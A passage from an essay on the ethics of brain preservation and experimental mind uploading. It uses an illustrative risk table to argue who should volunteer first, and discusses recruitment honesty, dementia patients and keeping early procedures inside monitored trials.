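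At present, preservation is a sensible gamble for someone who is dying and can afford it, but it is too unreliable to justify a delay that lets other people die. Relying on it too early is also dangerous, because a government that counted preserved people as saved might tolerate slow trials or neglect ordinary medicine. If preservation turned out not to work, the people who had died could not report the failure.

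### Who should go first?

Bostrom's formula can also be used for one person considering an experimental upload. Suppose that a successful upload lives 1,400 years, a failed one dies immediately, and researchers remove 10 per cent of the risk each year. Someone who wants the longest life on average should go ahead once the risk falls to these levels:

| Expected remaining life | Go ahead when risk is below |
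|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% |
| 5 years | 65% |
| 20 years | 32% |
| 40 years | 19% |
| 60 years | 13% |

The exact figures have all the same problems as the 1,400 years, but the order makes sense. A procedure that would be reckless for a healthy 25-year-old could be reasonable for someone with a year to live. Doctors already accept this reasoning with experimental cancer drugs, and since 2018 a US federal law has let some patients with life-threatening illnesses try drugs that have passed only the first stage of human testing.

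But a dying person may not need to be uploaded at once, because a preserved brain could be scanned later. If storage failed for 1 per cent of preserved brains each year, then by the same formula a preserved person should wait until the risk of uploading fell to about 8 per cent, which would take about 17 years from a starting risk of 50 per cent. Someone who trusts preservation should therefore want early access to good preservation, and can let others test uploading. With good preservation, most people who die during a trial of uploading could still benefit from its results, which considerably weakens the deaths argument for anyone who accepts destructive uploading. Preservation doesn't help selective optimists, who would have to be alive when gradual replacement became available.

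Some volunteers would still have to go first, and the best candidates would be people who understand that they could wait. They might volunteer anyway because they don't trust long-term storage or want to help the research. It would be wrong to recruit people by telling them that uploading was their only chance, particularly if the company running the trial also sold preservation.

People with early dementia are a harder case. They may have ten years to live, so the table would put them well behind a cancer patient, but the memories and character they hope to save are disappearing. By the time they die, their brains would be badly damaged. They might reasonably want the procedure years earlier, while they can still consent, but preserving a living brain would kill them if no revival ever came, and it would be a crime in most countries. It would be safer to start by offering them reversible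 or partial treatments, such as memory implants, and improving preservation for people who have just died.

The first people to undergo the procedure should do so as part of the trial. If dying patients could buy it outside the trial, clinics would have little reason to record what went wrong or to follow the uploads for years, and later patients would learn little from the earlier deaths. Researchers could admit people near death more freely than others and still give every volunteer the same memory tests, interviews with relatives and regular chances to stop.
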